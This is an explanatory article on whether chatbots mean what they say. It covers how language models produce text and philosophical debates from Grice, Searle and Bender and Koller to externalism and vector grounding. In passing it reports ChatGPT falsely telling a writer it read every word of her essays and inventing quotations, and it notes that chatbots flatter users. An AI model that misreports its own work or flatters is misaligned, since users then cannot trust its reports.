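# Do Chatbots Have Intentions or Care About Truth?

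## How chatbots produce text, and what meaning and intention are

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are computer programs that reply in ordinary language to whatever a user types. Each is built on a language model, which is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. The network is a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. The replies read like the speech of someone who knows things and wants to pass them on, but philosophers, linguists and computer scientists disagree about whether chatbots really mean anything by them. Some hold that the process producing the replies involves no understanding, no intention to communicate and no concern for truth. Others hold that any system that functions in the right way has beliefs and intentions, whatever it is made of.

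A good deal of this disagreement comes from people describing different parts of the machine, or using "mean" and "understand" in different senses.

### From a question to an answer

Suppose a user types "What is the capital of France?" The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are strings of characters that can be whole words, punctuation marks, or fragments with no clear meaning. It then replaces each token with a number, and from then on the model handles only numbers. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces with 359, 71 and 66291.

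Each token's number picks out a vector, a long list of numbers learned in training. The vector for "capital" starts out the same whether the text concerns cities, money or upper-case letters. A stack of layers then changes it. In each layer, an operation called attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a small network processes each position separately. Keller and Eisenmann give the example of "bat", whose vector may begin with features of both sport and animals, and lose the animal ones if "baseball" came earlier.

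Each layer mostly adds to a vector rather than replacing it, so information accumulates from layer to layer. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) gives an idealised example, "Michael Jordan plays". Attention carries information from "Michael" to the position of "Jordan", where the model uses the two names together to retrieve the association with basketball. Attention then carries that information to the last position, where the model uses it to predict the next word.

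Researchers have observed real models taking intermediate steps of this kind. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes a Claude model that was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features representing Texas became active first, and the answer "Austin" followed. When the researchers swapped the Texas features for California ones, the output changed to "Sacramento". This change is evidence that the model used those features to produce its answer, which finding them inside the network would not have shown. *PatchLens* (2026) makes the same point about the "logit lens", a technique that turns a half-processed vector into a guess at the next word.

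*MicroLens* (2026) found the same two steps in a small open model, Gemma-3-4B, and the same effect from the swap. It also tested 51 prompts that led from a city, through its country, to the country's capital. In 77% of these cases, however, the capital became readable at the same layer as the country or earlier, as it would if the model had memorised a shortcut from city to capital. So a model can use different methods to answer very similar questions correctly.

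At the end of the stack the model turns the last vector into a score *z* for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The operator sets the temperature, *T*. Suppose the output so far is "The capital of France is" and only three next tokens are possible, with invented scores of 6 for "Paris", 3 for "located" and 2 for "Lyon". At *T* = 1, their probabilities are 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. At *T* = 2, they are 73.6%, 16.4% and 10.0%. The program then either takes the most likely token or draws one at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process for the next token.

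In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) distinguishes the learned distribution from any particular sample. In the toy example at *T* = 1, about one draw in 58 begins a false sentence about Lyon, even though the same model assigns "Paris" a probability of 93.6%. This complicates any attempt to infer a model's beliefs from a single reply.

### Training, more training, and tools

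The weights come first from next-word training, or pretraining. The model is given a stretch of text, assigns probabilities to the next token, and incurs a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. With the figures above, the penalty is 0.07 if the text continues with "Paris" and 4.07 if it continues with "Lyon". Training adjusts the weights to lower the average penalty over a very large body of text. The penalty depends on what somebody wrote, not on facts about France, so if most authors had written "Lyon", the model would get a lower average penalty by giving "Lyon" the higher probability.

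Nearly all the chatbots people use have had further training, called post-training. Developers fine-tune the model on examples of instructions and good responses, then collect human ratings of its outputs and reward it for producing the kind that raters prefer. For some tasks they can reward correctness directly, by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution or running a program to see whether it passes its tests. Direct checks reward answers that are correct, at least according to the check. Human ratings can reward false answers, because raters often prefer a convincing reply that agrees with their own mistake, as Stone and Stojnić (2026) note in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* when discussing chatbots' tendency to flatter.

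Lin argues that post-training alters the same weights that encode the model's knowledge and skills, so it produces a different distribution rather than putting a polite mask over an unchanged predictor. Some filters do sit outside the model, but they are separate from post-training.

A finished product combines the model with instructions, stored notes about the user and often tools such as a search engine. Some of the model's outputs act as commands, such as a search query, and the program adds the results to the text from which the model predicts its next token. On FreshQA, a test of factual questions, Lin reports that adding retrieved material, without changing the model's weights, improved the accuracy of GPT-4, an OpenAI model, by 32.6–49.0% relative to the same model without it.

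Several well-known arguments, including the slogan that chatbots are "just autocomplete", describe only the product of next-word training. Murray Shanahan, a cognitive roboticist, once wrote that a "bare-bones" language model does not really know anything because it only predicts sequences, and readers took this as a verdict on chatbots in general. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan replied that the claim was about when the word "belief" is apt, and that it becomes more apt by degrees. A bare model is passive, so talk of its beliefs misleads. A simple chatbot at least behaves, but it cannot walk over to a pot and check whether there is water in it. Systems that take in images, fetch web pages or control a robot come closer to the creatures people invented the word "belief" to describe. Many current chatbots already do the first two, so an argument about the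 bare predictor needs extra steps to apply to them.

### What it takes to mean something

Philosophers distinguish sentence meaning, which is what a sentence means, from speaker meaning, which is what a person means. The two can differ. "Can you pass the salt?" is a question about an ability, but the diner who says it means that someone should pass the salt. A person can also mean something without using a sentence. For example, a woman may answer a question about how she feels by just pulling a bottle of aspirin out of her bag.

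The standard account of speaker meaning comes from the British philosopher Paul Grice, in a 1957 article. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication* builds it up through cases. Jones leaves Smith's handkerchief at the scene of a murder so that the detective will suspect Smith. Jones intends to produce a belief but has not told the detective anything, and the plan depends on the intention staying hidden. Suppose, then, that a speaker must also want the audience to recognise the intention. That is still too little. Andy shows Bob a photograph of Bob's wife being overfamiliar with another man. Andy wants Bob to draw the conclusion, and wants Bob to see that he wants it, yet the photograph does all the work, and Bob would have reached the same belief had he found it in a drawer. Grice concluded that a speaker means that *p* by an utterance when the speaker intends:

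1. that the audience come to believe that *p*;
2. that the audience recognise this intention;
3. that the recognition be part of the audience's reason for believing that *p*.

An intention with this structure is a communicative intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005) illustrates it with a driver who flashes her headlights at an oncoming car at night. The other driver comes to believe that his lights are off because she evidently wants him to believe it, and he sees no reason she would want that unless it were true. The flash alone is not evidence that his lights are off.

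This requires some grasp of an audience and what it believes, and a plan for changing those beliefs that works through the audience's recognizing it. That may be too demanding even for people. A student who answers "1815" in an oral exam on Waterloo is not trying to make the teacher believe it, since the teacher already knows. Grice dealt with this in 1968 by changing the intended effect, so that the hearer should come to think that the *speaker* believes that *p*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a harder case, a railway employee who reads out the departures because the job requires it and does not care whether any passenger believes them. The announcement still seems to communicate that the London train leaves at four. If so, showing that a chatbot lacks Grice's intentions would not be enough to show that it communicates nothing. A defender of Grice might answer that the railway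 company has the intentions and the employee only reads out the message, but the makers of chatbots could give a similar answer.

Grice is often said to have derived sentence meaning entirely from speakers' intentions, so that "snow is white" means what it does because of what people usually intend by it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a mistake about his later work, which also relied on rules linking sentences to what they express. On either reading, an English sentence gets its standing meaning from the practice of a whole community, and no single speaker's state of mind can remove it. It remains open whether a chatbot's output counts as a use of the English sentence or only looks like one.

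### Aboutness and understanding

"Intentionality" is a technical term for the property of being *about* something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* warns against confusing it with intention in the ordinary sense. A belief that Paris is crowded in August is about Paris, but the believer need not plan to do anything. An intention to visit Paris is also about Paris, and it helps bring about the trip. Intentions are a minority of the states that have intentionality. A state can also be about something that doesn't exist, as when people admire Sherlock Holmes. The Texas features inside Claude seem to be candidates for intentionality, but they are no evidence of an intention to inform anyone.

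Accounts of understanding also differ over whether it is an ability or something internal to a system. *Machine understanding*, a 2026 review by Chen, Grimm and colleagues, compares two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a table of past measurements and gets 83% of a test right. EQUATION computes *d* = ½*gt*², ignoring air resistance, and gets 76%. If understanding is an ability, and the test measures it, LOOK-UP understands falling objects better. If understanding is internal, EQUATION does, because it represents how distance depends on time. But LOOK-UP fails when a time is missing from its table, while EQUATION can still make a prediction, so someone who holds the ability view can also prefer EQUATION by insisting on new cases. Someone who thinks understanding is internal will still treat any test score, however high, as only indirect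 evidence. The philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man answers Chinese messages from a rule book without knowing Chinese, is likewise meant to show that performance is different from understanding.

Chen and colleagues add that some philosophers also require the right history, so that a word refers to Napoleon only if a chain of causes connects its user to Napoleon. Whether training on human text supplies such a chain is disputed.

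### Four questions about one sentence

With these distinctions in hand, "Do chatbots mean what they say?" breaks into four questions:

- Do the outputs mean anything?
- Does the system mean anything by them?
- Does it have beliefs and aims?
- Does it care whether it speaks truly?

The sentence "The capital of France is Paris" is meaningful and true whether it is printed or spoken, and whoever speaks it. A quiz card with the sentence printed on it means nothing by it and has no beliefs. An actor who speaks it as a line in a play has beliefs, and may care about truth, but is not telling the audience anything about France. A dinner guest who has no idea what the capital is, but wants to seem well travelled, does intend to tell the table that it is Paris. The guest doesn't care whether the claim is right, which is roughly what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit. A geography teacher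 who says the sentence to a class uses meaningful words, intends to communicate something by them, has an aim in doing so, and cares whether the claim is true.

Philosophers disagree about how meaning applies to a sentence produced by a chatbot. Stone and Stojnić use the example of Claude producing "Madrid is the capital of Spain". They argue that the output has its ordinary meaning, and deliberately leave aside whether Claude means anything by it. Part of their case is that complaints about chatbots presuppose meaning. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help choose among her essays. It assured her that it was reading "every word" and quoted lines she had never written. Those replies can only be false if they mean something. The example shows how naturally people interpret a chatbot's text, though a sceptic can say that the readers supply the interpretation.

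Hattiangadi and Schoubye take the sceptic's side in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025). They argue that conventions give English words their standing meanings, but that a communicative intention is needed to determine which conventions govern a particular use. On their view, if a chatbot has no communicative intentions, its words are meaningless. On Stone and Stojnić's view, its words could have meaning even if it has no such intentions.

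People divide differently over whether chatbots have beliefs and aims. Lin holds that current models have a working understanding of many subjects but lack unified beliefs or intentions. Someone who adopts Daniel Dennett's intentional stance treats a system as a rational agent when doing so predicts its behaviour well. They may attribute to a chatbot the belief that Paris is the capital of France and still doubt that it has the layered intentions in Grice's analysis. Simply saying that chatbots don't care about truth is not very informative, because the same is true of the quiz card, which nobody accuses of bullshit.

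## The argument that text alone cannot give meaning

Doubts about meaning in machines are much older than chatbots. They start from the fact that a computer handles symbols by their shape, and nothing in the shape of the word "Paris" connects it to a city.

### Searle's Chinese room

John Searle gave these doubts their best-known form in a 1980 article, *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with a supply of Chinese characters and a rule book in English. People outside pass him strings of characters. The rule book tells him which strings to pass back, and it identifies every character by shape alone. The incoming strings are questions, though he doesn't know it, and the rules are so good that his answers look like a native speaker's. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, and he does not understand a word of Chinese.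 In later work Searle spelled the reasoning out in steps:

1. Programs consist of syntax, that is, rules for handling symbols by their shape.
2. Minds have semantics, that is, thoughts that are about something.
3. Syntax is not sufficient for semantics.
4. So running a program is not sufficient for having a mind.

Critics mostly attack the claim that syntax is not sufficient for semantics, which rests largely on the story. According to the "systems reply", the man is only one component, like the processor in a computer, and the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Critics can respond that the man is now running a second system that does understand it, and that his own impressions are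 poor evidence about that system. Searle thought nobody would find this plausible unless they were already committed to the theory, but that appeals to intuition and adds no further argument.

In the "robot reply", the computer is inside a robot with cameras and limbs, so its symbols have some connection to things in the world. Searle said that people who make this reply already concede his point, because they are adding something to the program. He also doubted that the addition would help. Some of the characters the man receives might come from a camera, and some of those he sends out might move an arm, but he wouldn't know this and would still just be matching shapes.

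### The octopus

Searle's argument does not depend on where the rule book comes from. A language model gets its rules by learning from text, and two computational linguists, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, built an argument on that. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (NLU is natural language understanding), observed that such a system meets nothing but form, both when it runs and when its makers build it. By "form" they mean anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents:

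$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

Here *E* is the set of expressions and *I* the set of intents. A pair (*e*, *i*) belongs to *M* if a speaker can use *e* to evoke *i*, and understanding *e* means getting back from *e* to *i*. Their notion of intent is looser than Grice's, since it includes simply wanting to socialise. A further relation, *C*, pairs each expression with its standing meaning in a language. Someone who says "Open the window!" picks a sentence whose standing meaning suits what she wants, and the hearer works back from that standing meaning and the situation to what she wants. Both relations lead outside language, in this case to a window. The argument is then short:

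1. Meaning relates forms to something outside language.
2. A language model's training data contain only forms.
3. Forms alone carry too little information for anyone to learn that relation from them.
4. So a language model cannot learn meaning.

They use a story to support the claim about too little information. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate islands and exchange telegraph messages through an underwater cable. An extremely intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English but is very good at spotting statistical patterns, and it learns to predict B's replies. It has never seen a coconut and could not pick one out of a pile of objects. One day O cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

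O handles small talk well. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks how B's attempt went. O replies "Cool idea, great job!", which B used to say in similar-looking exchanges. A may be satisfied with this, but only because she does all the interpreting herself. Finally, A is chased by a bear and asks how to make a weapon from a couple of sticks she has. O has nothing useful to say. GPT-2, an OpenAI model of the time, replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller tried a similar plea on it.

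The story combines a claim about meaning with a prediction that O will give itself away, and the prediction has not held up well. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, pointed out that language models often give plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult, and that a superintelligent octopus should do better still. They retold the story so that the islanders may never notice the switch. The claim about meaning can survive this change, but it can no longer be tested by looking for a bad answer that reveals O's ignorance. Anyone who says that O's words mean nothing now has to rely on an intuition about how O produced them, much as Searle did.

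Bender and Koller also thought that more text would not help, because people constantly think of new things to say and O would have to memorise infinitely many replies. They underestimated how far a system can generalise from text. Still, some of the skill of today's chatbots comes from post-training, so their good answers do not show what text alone can do.

Another of Bender and Koller's thought experiments shows that their argument depends on what counts as "form". Suppose a model learns from all the Java programs on the code-sharing site GitHub but never sees any program's inputs or outputs. They say it would be unfair to ask this model to run a program, because its training data lack the necessary information. They concede that real code includes unit tests, which state what a program should output for a given input, and that a learner able to recognise these would have partial grounding.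 Post-training supplies such information directly when it runs a model's programs and rewards the ones that work. Bender and Koller say their argument does not apply to systems whose training goes beyond predicting strings, and the "just autocomplete" slogan has the same limit.

### Stochastic parrots

In 2021 Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell gave this view a name in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* ("stochastic" means involving chance). The paper described a language model as stitching together pieces of language according to how likely they are to combine, without reference to meaning. It mostly added a discussion of consequences. The encyclopedia entry *Stochastic parrot* lists the dangers named in the paper as environmental and financial costs, unknown biases in systems too opaque to inspect, and the potential for deception.

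People now use the phrase much more broadly. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a forum post, counts at least seven distinct claims made under that name. One popular version is that a model only predicts tokens, because training rewards it for predicting the next token. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call this the "redescription fallacy". The inference ignores post-training, and it treats the objective that shaped a system as a full description of what the system does. Eyes evolved because they helped animals reproduce, but a full description of what eyes do must also include seeing.

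In another version of the argument, models only repeat what they have memorised. Millière and Buckner report that models reproduce some passages word for word but also write text that appears nowhere in their training data, and that they can memorise only a limited amount. These findings do not count against Bender and Koller's own argument, because their octopus is highly intelligent and does not merely repeat messages. Even before ChatGPT, researchers were divided on whether a model trained only on text could understand language. In a 2022 survey cited in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half of those working on language processing agreed that it could, in some non-trivial sense.

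### Words that arrive with a history

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, agree that the arrangement of symbols does not determine what they stand for, but argue that a model receives more than that arrangement. The strings in its training data come from people who used them to talk about things. According to semantic externalism, this history of use can fix what a word refers to even if the speaker knows nothing about it.

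In their main example, ants at a picnic happen to leave a trail in the shape of "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends the same sentence as a text message. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false, because Kurt Gödel proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Now suppose that Luke had never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano until he read a single mistaken sentence crediting Peano with the proof. His only substantive belief about Peano is false of Peano but true of Gödel. If a speaker's beliefs determined what a name refers to, Luke's "Peano" would refer to Gödel and his message would be true. Since the message is false, the name must refer to Peano, and it does so through a chain of earlier uses that runs back through the sentence Luke read.

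The philosopher Hilary Putnam made a similar point about ordinary nouns. On an imaginary Twin Earth, the liquid in the rivers looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition. Before anyone knows any chemistry, people on the two planets have the same beliefs about what they call "water", yet their words refer to different liquids. Many people cannot tell an elm from a beech, but they still say something false if they call an elm a beech. They rely on others in their community who know the difference.

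Now suppose a language model learns from the sentence Luke read and outputs the same false claim. The model has no experience of Peano and cannot tell him from Gödel, but the same is true of Luke, so these shortcomings cannot be the reason to deny that the model's word refers. Mandelkern and Linzen instead ask whether the model belongs to a linguistic community whose use of "Peano" goes back to Peano. They find the arguments that it does not unconvincing, but they do not claim to have proved that it does. They address only whether the model's *words* refer, not whether the model itself refers to anything by them.

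They close with the example of Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth and whose only contact with the world is a screen of text controlled by brainwaves. Izzy learns to write "Get me out of here!" and sentences about Peano. Most people would accept that Izzy's words refer, which seems to show that reference doesn't require sensory contact with things. The example is weaker as a comparison with a language model, because Izzy evidently wants to get out, and people may accept that the words refer because Izzy has such wants and intentions.

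The main difficulty for the externalist reply also concerns intentions. Saul Kripke, a founder of externalism, held that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person they got it from. If Kripke hears the name "Napoleon" and decides to use it for a pet aardvark, he is no longer using it to refer to the emperor. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye use this passage to argue that a history of use is not enough without an intention to defer to it. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that some such intention may be necessary, but only a "lightweight" one, like that of a child who uses names correctly but could not explain what reference is. They leave open whether models have it.

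The aardvark example shows that intending to use a name for something different breaks the chain. A chatbot that uses "Napoleon" as its training data did has not renamed anything. The ants' trail does not refer, but the ants lack the right history as well as the intention to defer. Neither example shows whether a system with the history but not the intention can refer, and the sceptic takes a chatbot to be such a system.

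In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever try to explain what an AI system refers to without appealing to intentions. They propose that a system can refer to whatever object is the dominant causal source of a body of information it received in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that millions of people are called Muhammad, but a model has only one vector for the name. Either no one person is the dominant source, or Muhammad Ali is. If Ali is, then a bank's chatbot that tells a customer called Muhammad his credit score is referring to Ali instead of the customer.

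This objection is partly mistaken about how models work. Only the starting vector is the same for every Muhammad, and attention then changes it according to the context, as it does with "bat". But the objection is still a problem for the principle as Cappelen and Dever word it, because the principle mentions only training, and the chatbot receives the information about the customer during the conversation. They could extend the principle to cover what the model reads while in use. That would not answer Hattiangadi and Schoubye's deeper complaint that causes and effects are everywhere, and most effects do not represent their causes.

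### Meaning as relations among concepts

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the premise that meaning requires a connection to something outside language. They point out that people understand "aphid-sized accordion" although no such thing exists, and "justice" although there is no object to point at. Even "postage stamp" does not seem to get its meaning from a fixed set of objects. If a country issued stamps made of clear glass or larger than a house, people would still recognise them as stamps, because they are things you pay for and attach to a letter to have it delivered. On this "conceptual-role" view, the meaning of "stamp" lies mostly in its relations to "payment", "letter" and "delivery".

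Text can reveal such relations because people's concepts helped to produce it, just as the moon's movements can reveal the gravity that produces them. The octopus therefore has part of the meaning of "coconut" but lacks other parts, such as what a coconut looks like. Piantadosi and Hill compare the octopus to people who did not yet know that water is H₂O, who meant something by "water" even though their concept was incomplete.

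The view looks most plausible for logical words, which do not name anything. Piantadosi and Hill say that a symbol means AND only if it combines in the right way with symbols for TRUE and FALSE. Someone who uses "and" correctly will infer "A and B" from A together with B, and will infer either A or B from "A and B". Hattiangadi and Schoubye grant for the sake of argument that this is the right account of "and", and that a model's text follows these rules. They answer that many things have the same structure and mean nothing. An AND-gate is an electronic circuit that can give a high voltage only when both its inputs are high. With 1 for high and 0 for low, its behaviour matches the truth table for "and". The numbers do not even settle that the table is about "and", because it becomes the table for "or" if 1 stands for "false":

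| A | B | Output | If 1 is "true" | If 1 is "false" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | false *and* false: false | true *or* true: true |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | false *and* true: false | true *or* false: true |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | true *and* false: false | false *or* true: true |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | true *and* true: true | false *or* false: false |

Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that a model's "and" means conjunction only if the sentences it joins are already true or false. They think those sentences are meaningless because the model lacks the necessary intentions, so the objection depends on their main argument and cannot refute the conceptual-role view by itself. A defender of the view can add that the gate has only one small table, while a chatbot's "and" is connected to "not", "or", "both" and thousands of other words. Inference also distinguishes "and" from "or", since A follows from "A and B" but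 not from "A or B".

Words for things in the world are harder. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe an experiment in which researchers gave GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, some colour words with their RGB codes, the three numbers that specify a colour on a screen. The model then did well at producing codes for other colour words. Text evidently preserves a lot of the structure of colour. But RGB codes are text too, and matching structures are easy to find, so a match does not show what the words stand for. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) adds that conceptual-role theories have traditionally required sensitivity to how concepts combine and what follows from them, which is more than getting their similarities right.

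Twin Earth shows that relations among words do not supply reference. Suppose two models learn from word-for-word identical texts, one written on Earth and the other on Twin Earth. The relations among their vectors would be the same. An externalist would say that their words for water refer to different liquids, whereas someone who equates meaning with conceptual role would have to say that the words mean the same thing. Piantadosi and Hill avoid this choice by treating reference as a part of a word's role that is relevant for some words and not for others. It is surely relevant for "water" and "Peano", so a reply to Bender and Koller that covers the whole vocabulary probably needs something from both externalism and conceptual role theory.

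### The vector grounding problem

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how anyone could learn Chinese from nothing but a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each definition leads only to more unknown characters. He called this the symbol grounding problem. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that it returns for systems that process lists of numbers. Their "vector grounding problem" asks whether a language model's vectors and outputs represent anything outside language in their own right, or only because people interpret them that way.

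Researchers use "grounding" in several senses, which is part of the difficulty. It can mean linking a word's representation to sensory images, to other words, to a database, or to the shared understanding of two people in conversation. Coelho Mollo and Millière set these senses aside because each connects representations to further representations, whose own connection to the world still needs explaining, and this leaves reference. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that reference is the relevant kind but argues that the problem is still unsolved.

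Drawing on theories of how brain states represent things, Coelho Mollo and Millière, in a later post on *The Vector Grounding Problem*, state two conditions for reference:

1. The internal state carries information about something in the world, perhaps through a long chain of causes.
2. Evolution, learning or training favoured the state *because* it carries that information.

The selection requirement addresses the objection that most effects do not represent their causes. Smoke carries information about fire, but it has no function, so it cannot misrepresent anything. A brain cell that evolved to detect edges does have a function, so it misrepresents what is there when it fires with no edge present.

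Text can satisfy the condition about information. Most people know of enriched uranium only through what others have said or written, and their thoughts are still about uranium. The condition about selection is harder to meet, because next-word training rewards a model for matching what somebody wrote, whether or not it is true. Coelho Mollo and Millière's main answer is post-training. When developers reward a model for accurate answers, its success depends on how the world is, and training preserves internal states that help it get the facts right.

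How well this works depends on what the training rewards. If raters prefer a convincing answer to a true one, training may favour states that track what raters will believe. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) argues that models do represent the world, but acknowledges that the training puts no direct pressure on truth. Coelho Mollo and Millière can reply that a representation need not be reliable, since prey animals often react to predators that are not there. But their argument needs the standard to be accuracy, even if the model often falls short of it, and human approval is a different standard. Their case is therefore stronger where answers are checked by a program or against a known solution. They also suggest, more tentatively, that prediction alone might be enough in narrow domains such as board games, where keeping track of the position helps a model predict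 the next legal move.

Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on the post, objected that engineers also select the internal states of a simple feedback controller because they guide successful behaviour. The comparison is fair, and Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept it, since they say that having states with content does not imply having a mind or understanding language.

### Images, robots and tools

Many current chatbots learn from images as well as text, so the premise that they receive only form is no longer true of them. Bender and Koller accept that a model could learn some meaning if its training data connect words with pictures. Without that connection, they say, a model trained on a large amount of English text and a large collection of photographs could not answer questions about what a photograph shows.

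Searle's answer to the robot reply gives a reason to doubt that images would help, because a photograph reaches the model as more numbers. Coelho Mollo and Millière make a similar point with an imaginary brain implant that records everything millions of people see, hear and do from birth. A network that learned to predict the next few seconds of these recordings would have very rich sensory representations, but it would still be learning from records of other people's contact with the world, as a language model does. They conclude that images are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference, which depends instead on whether training selected the model's internal states because they carry information about things.

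The same test separates different kinds of robot. Attaching a finished language model to a robot body to turn spoken requests into commands does not change how the model's internal states were formed. Systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics, however, learn from images, language, and the robot's body positions and movements. Their training can favour an internal state because it helped the robot act successfully. Coelho Mollo and Millière regard these systems as the more interesting cases.

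Tools differ in a similar way. A search engine mostly returns more text that people have written, though it can connect a chatbot to events that happened after its training. Running a program returns a result that nobody wrote down beforehand, so the model can be wrong about it regardless of what was in its training texts. A tool added only after training supplies new information without changing what the model's weights were selected to do. If developers reward the model for using the tool successfully, they also change what the weights are selected for. It then becomes less clear whether the content belongs to the model or to the whole loop of model, memory and tools.

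None of this fully meets Bender and Koller's definition, which ties meaning to what speakers are trying to communicate. A captioned photograph shows what "coconut" stands for, but not what someone wants when they mention coconuts. Bender and Koller cite experiments in which toddlers learned a new word from a person who was attending to the same object as they were, but not from a voice behind a screen. Human ratings come closer to meeting the definition than photographs do, because they depend partly on whether an answer gave someone what they wanted, but the model receives only a reward.

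## The argument that meaning needs a speaker's intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept a good deal of semantic externalism. Their objection, in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, is that the history of a word often leaves several meanings open, and only a speaker's intention can choose between them. The argument itself is short:

1. Words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has suitable intentions.
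2. Language models have no such intentions.
3. So the outputs of language models are meaningless.

If the conclusion is right, a chatbot means nothing by "The capital of France is Paris", and the words on the screen do not state that Paris is the capital of France either.

### Bats, boots and a tall child

Suppose Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in the window, mistakes it for the animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, so they assume she is talking about one. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what Sita said is false. If so, her intention fixed the meaning of "bat", because the audience's interpretation would have made the sentence true. They allow that people who simply repeat a sentence they have overheard borrow the original speaker's meaning, perhaps without knowing what it was.

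The sentence "Malik is quite tall" contains no ambiguous word, but "tall" needs a comparison group. Malik is five years old and 130 cm tall, and the average for boys his age is 102–109 cm, a figure Hattiangadi and Schoubye credit to ChatGPT. The sentence is true if it compares him with other five-year-old boys and false if it compares him with people in general. His babysitter, Sita, says it with the boys in mind, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that her intention settles what she has said. On their view, the same sentence from a language model would have no definite meaning because no such intention would be behind it.

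They add in passing that the model must not be "piggy-backing" on a user's prompt. This qualification matters a lot for chatbots, because their replies nearly always follow a prompt. If a parent types that Malik is five and asks whether 130 cm is tall for his age, the parent has already supplied the comparison.

Cases like these would show at most that some outputs are incomplete, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye give a more general argument to cover all of them. Marks and sounds mean nothing by themselves, and infinitely many possible languages could assign different meanings to the same strings. Conventions settle what a string means in a given community, but they differ between communities. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canada and may be about a car in Britain. Something must determine which conventions apply to a particular use, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye say only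 the speaker's intention can. The intention has limits, since Sita cannot use "boot" for part of a car in Toronto, where she has no reason to expect anyone to understand her.

This step is less secure than the case of the bat. The place and the audience might also determine which conventions apply. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that everything around Sita favoured the cricket bat, yet her intention still determined what she meant. That shows that an intention can override the surroundings, but it leaves open what the surroundings can determine when there is no intention.

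The argument also needs an account of intention that ordinary speakers satisfy. People don't consciously decide to follow the conventions of English before they speak, and small children speak well without having the concept of a convention. So Hattiangadi and Schoubye require only *implicit* intentions. Sita has two concepts, one for each kind of bat. If the animal concept is part of the belief that leads her to speak, she implicitly intends to talk about the animal. An implicit intention is therefore a connection between an internal representation and what someone does. People can plausibly meet this requirement, but researchers can also look for such a connection inside a language model.

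### Do language models lack these intentions?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that models lack a speaker's intentions partly because tokens need not be meaningful parts of words, so tokenisation discards information about which units carry meaning before the model processes the text. Stone and Stojnić reply that human listeners face a similar problem. Speech is a continuous stream, and the same sounds can be "I want a racket" or "I want to rack it", so listeners have to work out where the words are. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, make a related point about photocopiers, which respond to ink but still reproduce words reliably. Chatbots write whole words in grammatical order, so they evidently recover the divisions that tokenisation ignores.

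A more direct reason is that "bat" starts with the same vector whether it stands for the animal or the equipment. If that vector stayed the same, no state involving it could determine which one the model's output is about. But attention changes the vector, as it does with "Muhammad".

Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, tested three models, from the small GPT-2 to the 64-layer Qwen2.5-32B, on pairs of sentences such as "The car trunk holds luggage" and "The tree trunk grows tall". At each layer, they measured how far apart the shared word's two vectors pointed, with 0 meaning the same direction. In Qwen the median distance rose from 0.38 in the early layers to 0.63 in the middle ones, then fell to 0.42. Changes in word order had a much smaller effect. In the middle layers of Llama-3.2-3B,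 the distance was 0.55 for ambiguous words but only 0.22 for words that had changed places, like "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". "Bat" was a candidate for these measurements but failed the initial checks, so the evidence comes from words like "trunk".

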